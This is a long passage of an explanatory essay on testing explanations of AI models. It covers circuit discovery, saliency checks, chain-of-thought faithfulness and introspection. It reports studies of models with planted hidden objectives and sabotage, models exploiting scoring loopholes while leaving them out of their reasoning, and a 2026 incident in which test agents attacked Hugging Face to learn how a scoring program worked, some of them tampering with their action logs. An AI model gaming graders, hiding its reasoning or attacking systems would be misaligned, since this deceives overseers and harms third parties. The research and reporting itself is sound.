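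This can't happen on average over all applicants, because knowing one more answer never makes decisions harder to predict overall. Bassan and colleagues use this fact to prove that reasons for a model's behaviour across a fixed dataset are fast to find, even for a neural network. The method starts with all the inputs, repeatedly drops the one that matters least, and stops when any further removal would take the average below the threshold. For a model with 20 inputs, this takes at most 210 evaluations of the average. A regulator could use such a method to learn which inputs a lender relies on in general, but not to learn why one applicant was refused.

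Researchers can also make the search for the reasons behind a single output manageable by assuming that the problem with the job never arises. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for reasons made up of concepts that a person can name, such as "harbour" in a picture that a model has classified as a ship. They erase concepts from the model's internal representation of the picture and see whether the answer changes. With 20 concepts, proving that "harbour" alone is sufficient for the answer "ship" would take over 500,000 runs of the model's last part. If restoring an erased concept never changes an answer that already matches the original, one run is enough: they can erase everything except "harbour" and see whether the answer is still "ship". They report experimental support for this assumption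 in the models they tested. It would fail wherever a restored concept counted strongly against the original answer, as the job counts against a refusal.

### Searching for circuits

The same kind of analysis applies to a network's internal parts. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the search for circuits in MLPs. One problem is to find a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output for one input when all other units are removed. This problem and many of its variants are NP-hard. Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty. For many of the hard problems, they also rule out fast methods that come close to the best circuit or find it with high probability. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons, but each extra neuron doubles the number of subsets.

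These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that any particular language model is hard to analyse. Software often solves large scheduling problems that are NP-hard in general, because real timetables have structure that the worst cases lack. Existing circuit-finding methods often return circuits that don't match the network's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that these failures suggest real networks are no easier to analyse than the theory implies, but the failures could also come from poor methods.

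We can also settle for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one known breaking point, a unit whose removal stops the circuit from working. It may also contain units that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues prove that such circuits are fast to find. The XOR network with four hidden units shows why this is plausible. For the input (1, 0), the output stays 1 when we remove h1 and then h2, but changes to 0 when we also remove k1. So k1 and k2 form a quasi-minimal circuit with k1 as its breaking point, even though k2 is inactive for this input and could also be removed.

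If the full network produces the output and the empty one doesn't, then removing units one at a time, in any order, must at some point break the output. We can find a removal that does this by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about ten runs for 1,000 units. The units left just before that removal form a sufficient circuit, and the circuit depends on the unit removed next. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change the behaviour. But a different order can give a different circuit, so the method doesn't narrow down the rival explanations. The unit may also not matter in the full network, where other units can compensate for its removal.

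### When an explanation is simpler than the model

The complexity results would stop mattering if computers became unimaginably fast, but an argument in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) would still hold. The complexity of a model f is measured by K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f. An explanation g is a simpler model that stands in for f. If K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a small constant, g must give a different output from f for at least one input. This follows because, if g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no greater than K(g).

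For example, the formula income − 3·debt + 2 is shorter than the loan network's three equations but gives the wrong score for applicants with no debt. The theorem guarantees that such an error exists, but the error may be small, rare or irrelevant to anyone who will ever apply for a loan.

How much error we should expect from an explanation depends on how much structure the model has. If a model gives a random yes or no to every possible input, Rao's counting argument shows that an explanation up to about 18% as long as the full list of answers must almost always be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for almost any explanation shorter than the full list, which is too strong, because a program that stored all but a tiny fraction of the answers would be shorter than the list and almost always right. A trained network that generalises to new cases is far from random,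 so it should be possible to explain it much more accurately, although nobody knows how much more accurately for a language model.

The number of inputs also matters. One general way to describe a model whose output changes smoothly is to divide the range of each input into ten parts and list one output for each combination. The list has 100 entries for two inputs and 10²⁰ for 20. Some models have much shorter descriptions. For example, a linear model with 20 inputs needs only 20 weights and a constant. The listing method gives an idea of how long a description can get when a model has no structure beyond smoothness.

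Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. This follows only if an explanation has to predict the model's output for every possible input, which an explanation of one decision doesn't have to do. Rao also argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in a limited region. For example, the loan formula makes no errors within its range. The statement that the refused applicant would have been approved with a debt of 10,000 is even shorter and exactly true, but it doesn't apply to other applicants.

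## How can an explanation be tested against the network?

Running the loan network once is enough to check that the refused applicant would have got the loan with a debt of 10,000. But a single run can't confirm the broader claims in most explanations, such as that one input caused the output and another didn't, or that a handful of units produce a behaviour. Researchers have developed many tests for such claims, but a wrong explanation can pass any one of them.

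### Deleting inputs

In a deletion test, we replace the inputs that an explanation names with zero or an average value. In a sufficiency test, we keep those inputs and replace the rest. If the explanation is right, the output should change in the first test and stay the same in the second.

| Change | Income | Debt | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | −3 | Refusal |
| Delete the debt | 4 | 0 | 4 | Approval |
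| Delete the income | 0 | 3 | −4 | Refusal |
| Raise the income | 9 | 3 | 2 | Approval |

Deleting the debt turns the refusal into an approval, while deleting the income changes nothing. The third row is also a sufficiency test for the debt, and the debt passes. The explanation "her debt caused the refusal and her income did not" therefore passes both tests, but the last row shows that it is wrong. The income seemed irrelevant only because deleting it lowered it from 4 to zero, whereas raising it would have led to an approval.

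Passing the test therefore shows that an input mattered compared with whatever replaced it, which is the baseline problem again. A photograph with a grey square pasted over it may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the picture is strange rather than because the hidden part was important.

### Deleting parts of the network

Researchers also use deletion to test circuits. Let M be the network, C the proposed circuit, and F the output when only the parts in brackets remain. *Evaluating Explanations* sets out three common criteria:

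- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K of the other parts such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's output substantially.

The XOR network with four hidden units shows why completeness is needed. The circuit made of h1 and h2 is faithful because it gives the right output for all four inputs. It is also minimal, because removing either unit makes some output wrong. But it is incomplete, because if we remove both units, the empty circuit outputs 0 for (1, 0), while the rest of the network still outputs 1 because k1 is active. All four units together meet all three criteria.

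Completeness takes a lot of computation to check, since a circuit of 20 parts has over a million subsets. The criteria also conflict, and sometimes no circuit can satisfy all three. Even when a circuit satisfies them, we learn only which parts matter, not what each part does. Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of interpretations for a typical XOR circuit.

### Swapping activations

Swapping California for Texas tested a claim about what particular features do. Interchange-intervention accuracy is a way to score many such swaps.

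Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, applies the idea to a whole explanation at once. The explanation must specify which parts of the network matter and which facts about the input each part responds to. Software then replaces activations with their values on other, randomly chosen inputs, making every swap that should be harmless if the explanation is right. The researchers measure how much of the network's performance remains.

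Suppose someone claims that h2 indicates only whether an applicant owes more than 10,000. An applicant with an income of 9 and a debt of 3 has an h1 of 6, an h2 of 2 and a score of 2, which means approval. If the claim were true, we could replace this applicant's h2 with that of anyone else who owes more than 10,000 without changing the score. But using the h2 of 3 from someone with a debt of 4 lowers the score to 0 and turns the approval into a refusal. The size of the debt also matters, so the claim is false.

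If an explanation passes, the differences it treats as irrelevant can be ignored, at least on average. It may still be a poor explanation. For example, the claim that every detail of the input matters to every part of the network can never fail, because it leaves nothing to swap. A poor explanation can also pass because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

### Randomising the weights

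Some explanations barely depend on the network. Researchers discovered this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively, or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a linear model, w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2), so new weights must produce a new explanation. In a second check, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels, from which a network can't learn anything about the objects.

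Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). The others produced similar-looking maps whether the network had been trained on the task, trained on random labels, or given random weights. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of Guided Backpropagation, which alters the gradients as it traces them back towards the image. Its map stayed much the same even after the whole network had been randomised. A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unaltered did respond to random weights.

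Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, because a picture computed from the weights by an arbitrary formula would also change whenever the weights did, without explaining anything.

### Checking the labels on neurons

Circuit tracing relies on labels such as "Texas", which can also be wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 ways of scoring such labels. In its example, a neuron is active for pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the activating images that fit the label. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

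| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, the label "animal" is too broad but has the same recall as "pet", and "dog" is too narrow but has the same precision. Oikarinen and colleagues based two general tests of scoring methods on these failures. In the missing-labels test, they removed a correct label from a random half of the examples it applied to. In the extra-labels test, they added the label to random other examples until it applied to twice as many. A scoring method passed if the altered label scored noticeably lower than the correct one for over 90% of neurons, both in simulations and in real vision and language models.

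Five methods passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and two measures that combine precision and recall (F1 and AUPRC). Recall never fell in the extra-labels test. This matters because perhaps the most common check on a label is to show people the strongest activating examples and ask whether they fit it, which amounts to measuring recall. Correlation also failed the extra-labels test when half the examples came from the strongest activations, a sampling method that several studies of language models have used.

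Most failures occur because the neuron or feature is rarely active. If a neuron is active for one input in 1,000, a label that fits that input and one other is still right for 99.9% of inputs. Learned features are often active at least this rarely, because their training penalises activity.

A label can score well by describing what activates a neuron without describing how the neuron affects the network's output. "Debt above 10,000" would be a perfect label for h2 even if the last step of the loan network did not use h2.

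### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A good explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this from unplanned model behaviour. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent look for unexpected answers and edit the prompts to find the causes.

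In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short function, randomNum(max, min), and misstated the range of numbers it returns in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

Each edit can be used to test predictions because its effect is already known. A second agent read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, which lists active features, or one of two systems that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues found this with two target models and with predicting agents from three companies.

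The tools changed the agent's answers and sometimes improved them, but other tool outputs missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked one tool for explicit statements that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and found them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

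The agent could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The finding therefore doesn't apply to attribution graphs that researchers have confirmed by intervention. Passing such a test also wouldn't show that an explanation is correct. The rival account of the XOR network, which says the last step gives 1 whenever "or" differs from "and", predicts every ordinary output correctly but is wrong about what happens inside.

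### Stability and agreement

If a tiny change to a photograph leaves the classification alone but completely changes the explanation, we have reason to distrust the explanation. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn this thought into two criteria. The first, explanation method robustness, applies to one method at a time. Let z and z′ be two cases, each consisting of an input and its output, and let X(z) be the method's explanation of z. With d′ measuring how different two cases are, and d how different two explanations are, the method must satisfy

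d′(z, z′) < ε ⇒ d(X(z), X(z′)) < δ  
d′(z, z′) > ε′ ⇒ d(X(z), X(z′)) > δ′

Schuster and Boge's first criterion is that similar cases should get similar explanations and different cases should get different ones. The thresholds for similarity and difference depend on the context, and they allow exceptions because two different cases can occasionally share an explanation. They apply the same criterion to similar and different networks. The second criterion, explanatory robustness, is that several methods with the same purpose should agree about the same case but not across different cases.

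Popular methods fail both demands. Schuster and Boge cite experiments in which adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of saliency map but not the network's predictions. Cynthia Rudin found the opposite fault in maps that were nearly identical for two radically different predictions. The saliency maps that barely changed when the network's weights were randomized fail the demand that different networks get different explanations, and the disagreements between attribution methods violate explanatory robustness.

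The first demand may be too strict for some faithful explanations. For an applicant with an income of 4, the slope of the score with respect to debt is −1 just below a debt of 10,000 and −3 just above it, because h2 switches on there. A method that reports the slope correctly must give quite different explanations to two almost identical applicants on either side of that debt. Schuster and Boge also accept that the criteria don't guarantee truth, since several stable methods can agree and all be wrong. They suggest testing how well robustness tracks correctness on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known.

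### Planting the answer

Researchers can test explanations against a known answer by running an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden property and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 game at Anthropic, the property was a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

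People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so researchers now often use AI agents as investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the same objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were essential to success. Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so the figures may be too favourable.

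AuditBench is much broader, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, using example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models from disclosing it. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

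With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text rather than as chat. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40% to 47% on average for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 points for models with the stronger training against confession. Sometimes the agent failed despite good evidence. For example, a tool showed it features for competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding.

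How easily investigators find a planted behaviour also depends on the training method used to plant it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often. The success rates of four interpretability techniques still varied widely with the method. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had included it in the model's original training, which is closer to how unplanned behaviour arises. It was usually harder still when a model had learned the quirk from another model's answers.

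Karvonen and colleagues suggest one reason earlier planted tests were easy. Narrow extra training can leave a concept active in the model even when nothing in the prompt relates to it, so an investigator only has to notice the unrelated concept. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, where it doesn't stand out.

Anthropic has also tested its audit procedure on models for which the right answers were known in advance. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. Another limitation is that auditing games in general test whether investigators can discover what a model tends to do, which they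 can sometimes do by asking clever questions, without being able to explain any of its outputs.

### Choosing between explanations that pass

When several explanations pass the tests, we need another way to choose between them. *Evaluating Explanations* collects qualities that philosophers of science value in theories, on the view that explanations with these qualities are more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the data it was made to fit, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to new data. The list also includes simplicity, unification (explaining many things together) and appeal to general laws.

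Another virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. *Evaluating Explanations* defines this as being at a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity

so that no small edit improves the explanation's accuracy by more than it adds in complexity. Suppose someone says that the loan network refuses everyone who owes 30,000 or more. On meeting an approved applicant with an income of 9 and a debt of 3, they add an exception for her, and then another for the next such applicant. A rule that can absorb any counterexample in this way is easy to vary. The three equations are hard to vary, because changing any number in them makes them wrong.

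According to the paper, the most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. In its assessment, work on circuits does well on accuracy but badly on unification and general laws, because researchers usually study each circuit in isolation.

Its preferred approach is the compact proof, which uses an explanation to prove a guarantee about the network's performance. Better explanations give stronger guarantees and shorter proofs. For example, the loan network approves only scores of 2 or more, and we can prove, without running it on every such applicant, that it refuses everyone who owes at least 30,000 and earns less than 90,000. A higher income never lowers the score and a higher debt never raises it, so none of these applicants can score more than someone with an income just under 9 and a debt of 3 (in tens of thousands). That score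 is just under 6 − 4 = 2, so the network refuses them all. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

The virtues can conflict, and the paper concedes that researchers have no settled measure of simplicity. Simplicity is also unlikely to be a good guide to the truth about every network. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that broadly capable networks store many arbitrary facts, the simplest account of such a network could easily be false.

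### Is the explanation any use?

*Evaluating Explanations* counts practical usefulness as a form of fruitfulness. Researchers have tested learned features on jobs such as removing unwanted knowledge from a model or building more reliable classifiers. The comparison with simpler methods is what makes this a demanding standard, and Google DeepMind's team adopted it when it decided to try simple methods first. A tool may seem to help an investigator who would have done just as well by reading the conversation. (Whether an explanation helps the person affected by a decision is a separate question, which requires experiments with people.)

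By this standard, recent results are discouraging for tools that read activations. In AuditBench they did worse than good prompting, and in Karvonen and colleagues' test they provided no useful information beyond the transcript. Some researchers reply that such tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked at four published cases where one of the tools had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated some of the prompts in its training data into English but not the responses. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

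Usefulness is an imperfect test of an explanation. A classifier can be useful without explaining anything, and a true explanation may add nothing when an easier method gives the same answer. Investigators need interpretability tools most when the text gives no clue, for example when a model may have recognised that it was being evaluated without mentioning it. In such cases, nobody has an independent answer to check the tools against. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is why performance on checkable questions matters, since a tool that fails on those is less likely to work on questions no one can check.

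## Can a model, or a person, report the causes of its own answers?

The simplest way to find out why a language model gave an answer is to ask it. We do the same with people and usually accept the reasons they give. Psychologists have spent decades checking such reasons against causes they secretly arranged, and AI researchers now run similar experiments on language models.

### Stockings and photographs

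In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which researchers influenced people's behaviour and then asked them to explain it. In one of their own experiments, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the pair they thought was best. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of the shoppers picked the pair on the far right and 12% picked the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

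Another experiment suggests where such reasons come from. Participants read a job application, rated the applicant, and estimated how much various details had affected their ratings, such as the applicant spilling coffee during an interview. The researchers had varied these details between participants, so they could calculate the real effects. They also asked outsiders, who never saw the application, to guess the effects of such details. The guesses closely matched the participants' reports, and for most of the ratings neither matched the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same everyday theories an outsider would use, and that these explanations are correct only when the theory happens to be.

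Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% if we count those who later claimed to have noticed something. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, with about as much detail and confidence as they gave for their real choices. One mentioned liking the woman's earrings, although the woman they had chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

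Critics draw narrower conclusions from both sets of experiments. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that each participant in the application study read only one version, so nobody could have observed the effect in their own mind, because it was a difference between groups who had read different versions. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggest that the shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. Position would then matter only because it determined which pair came last, and a shopper who cited the quality of the knit would be correctly reporting the judgement that led to the choice. On the interventionist view, the judgement and the position are both causes, but the shopper could have noticed only the judgement.

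The way researchers ask also affects the accuracy of the answers. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report more accurately on what they are thinking during a task than on why they did something earlier. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but had an interviewer help some participants recall the moment of choosing. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps. Choice blindness may therefore result as much from inattention and poor memory as from a lack of insight. But people in the original experiment sincerely gave reasons that can't have produced their choices, so the fluency and confidence of an explanation are weak evidence that it is true.

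### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought resembles the thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon studied. A model writes it before the answer, so the text can affect the answer. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tested this effect by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. The answer depended heavily on the text in some tasks but hardly changed in others.

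A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning and also on something that reasoning leaves out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such omissions by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Others involved misconduct, such as a message giving the answer and stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. If a model switched to the hinted option when the hint was added, the hint was very probably a cause, after allowing for random switching. A faithful chain of thought should then mention the hint.

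| Model | Mentioned the hint, all types | Mentioned the hint, misconduct types |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 29% |

Brevity doesn't explain why the models left out the hints, since Claude's chains of thought averaged about 2,100 tokens when they omitted the hint and 1,400 when they mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the loophole on over 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

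*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still reports that models acknowledge planted hints in only a minority of chains of thought. But the rate varies a good deal with the model and the hint. James Chua and Owain Evans found in 2025 that DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Later that year METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated Anthropic's experiment but chose hints that took several steps of calculation to use. The chains of thought then almost always showed the model using the hints.

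A transformer's design suggests that a chain of thought is better evidence about long plans than about small influences, such as a bias towards a particular answer. A model can use a simple hint within a single forward pass, without writing anything about it. If a calculation is too long for one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

Models also leave out causes when no hint has been planted. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked again with the two swapped. Sometimes a model argued for "yes" both times, citing different facts. GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself this way on 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04% when it reasoned at length. These figures aren't comparable with the hint results, because a model can be consistent and still leave out a cause.

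### Carrying the one

Circuit tracing showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku used separate paths to compute the last digit and the approximate size of 36 + 59. But when asked afterwards how it had got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Anthropic's researchers suggest that Haiku learned to describe addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to add within a forward pass without them. If so, its description, like the shoppers' reasons, draws on how people commonly explain such things. A schoolchild or a different model would describe the sum the same way without knowing anything about Haiku's activations, so the description is no evidence of self-knowledge. It is still a valid proof that 95 is correct, which is probably what most people who ask want.

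If Haiku had written out the schoolbook steps before answering, carrying the one might have been part of how it reached 95. So the same sentence can be faithful as part of a chain of thought but unfaithful as an explanation given afterwards.

### Can a model detect its own internal states?

A transformer's design does not rule out accurate reports. While a model writes its explanation, attention lets each new token draw on activations from earlier positions, including those that led to the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a "privileged access hypothesis", which holds that models use these activations and, when asked in the right way, can report internal states that an outsider could not reliably infer from their behaviour.

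To test this hypothesis, researchers compare a model's reports about itself with what other models can work out about it. The results so far are mixed:

| Task | Did the model do better than other models? |
|---|---|
| Predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations | Yes |
| Explain its own internal computations | Yes |
| Judge sentences in line with the probabilities it assigns to them | No |
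| Predict its own sampling temperature | No |

Both successes followed extra training for the task. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models often can't explain their own computations without such training, though a small amount is enough. The training also changes the model slightly, so the model giving the explanation isn't quite the one it explains.

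*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not simply infer the state from its own earlier text. The model must also represent the state as its own, instead of just outputting the state's content. For example, a model that writes "I am thinking about love" because researchers have stimulated the word "love" doesn't meet this last condition.

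Lindsey tested whether Claude models could notice changes to their own activations. For example, he recorded the activations for a text in capital letters, subtracted those for a control text, and added the difference to the residual stream while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing any text from which it could have inferred the change. Under the best conditions, Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and warns that other details in the replies may be invented.

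The effect also appears in models that outsiders can examine, but often weakly. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model with 32 billion weights gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, although better prompting greatly improved detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the mechanism in Google's Gemma-3-27B. Certain features promote the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates other features, which suppress the default ones. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept.

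A model's reports about itself also depend on how developers trained it to talk. Before its final stages of training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The finished model made no false claims but, at a moderate injection strength, detected only 10.8% of real injections. When researchers removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals, it detected 63.8% and made false claims 7.3% of the time. A model that denies noticing anything may therefore simply have learned to deny such things.

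In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel dispute what these experiments detect. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had altered its activations, so a correct answer could be a response to either the unusual state or the alteration. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. The researchers couldn't test Claude this way because outsiders can't access its activations.

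They also re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did just as well. When the researchers chose labels that couldn't be inferred from the input's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

Singh and colleagues add that accuracy alone wouldn't show that a model monitors itself in any deeper sense, since a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large could also be very accurate. Such a program might still be useful to someone who only wants a causal explanation, but it doesn't identify the cause if it can't distinguish an unusual prompt from an altered activation.

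Most of these experiments test whether a model can report what state it is in, not which state produced its answer. In one that comes closer to testing the latter, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if Claude had written it. When asked about the word, Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the activations preceding the word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, unlike the answers of choice-blind participants. But Lindsey had supplied both the word and the concept, so the concept hadn't produced the word, and Claude, like those participants, had accepted a choice it hadn't made.

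The strongest evidence that models can report the causes of their answers comes from work by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues summarise. Models trained to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision then reported those weights accurately. But the reports may reflect stored knowledge of how the model tends to decide, rather than observation of a particular decision. Similarly, a loan officer may know that she usually counts debt double without knowing whether she did so for a particular application.

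### What evidence would earn the name of explanation?

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers give language models too much credit for explaining human decisions. A model can deserve credit for predicting people's choices and for writing plausible reasons for them. Having both abilities doesn't show that the reasons are the real ones, because a system could combine an accurate predictor with a separate component that writes a plausible reason for each prediction.

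Suppose a model predicts which gambles people accept and attributes their choices to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. Wang asks for four things before calling this an explanation:

- **A definite target.** The claim must be about sensitivity to losses, and not also about general caution or whatever else turns out to fit.
- **A comparison with weaker rivals.** One rival is a program that learns which gamble the person chose and then writes a psychologically literate reason. If it would pass the same test, the test is no evidence of explanation.
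- **Evidence suited to the target.** Researchers could describe the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain, and check whether choices change as loss aversion predicts.
- **A limited scope.** Success with gambles in one group of people doesn't extend to medical or moral decisions.

Wang's standard of comparing an explanation with weaker rivals applies easily to models' explanations of their own answers, though Wang's argument isn't about those. Haiku's account of its addition fails the comparison, because a model that had never done the sum would write the same thing. The hint experiments provide the right kind of evidence for what they test, because they vary the supposed cause and compare the answers. Wang also points out that a model explaining a person's decision might accurately report why it predicted the choice and still be wrong about why the person made it.

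### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

Investigators needed this kind of explanation after July 2026, when roughly 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, conclude that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how a program would score their work, not to steal the answers.

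Their evidence was mostly text, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave around the time they joined the attack. In this group, 97 of the agents mentioned information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. The scoring program was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%.

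These figures are less reliable than they appear. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. The classifying model had also powered about 5% of the agents, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Some agents had tampered with the records of their actions, although the cases the investigators found were small tests.

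The result is an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had found another way to produce the answers, but believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. Stolen answers would therefore have been of little use, while details of the scoring program might have helped them fool it. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, but a false belief can still explain behaviour that would otherwise seem pointless. The agents' actions fit this belief. For example, they became less interested in the attack when it produced nothing useful about the scoring.

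The chain-of-thought research gives some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning here. Their plans took many steps and required cooperation, so they had to write out much of their reasoning. But an influence they didn't need to write down could be missing from all 1,300 transcripts. The explanation also implies that agents who knew the scoring program checked only the final answer would have had much less reason to attack. Nobody has tested this, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't because they were unable to run the main model involved.

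The explanation also does not describe any internal mechanism or show how training produced the agents' willingness to attack. Establishing either would require different evidence. The Decoder reports that METR now wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### Are machines held to a double standard?

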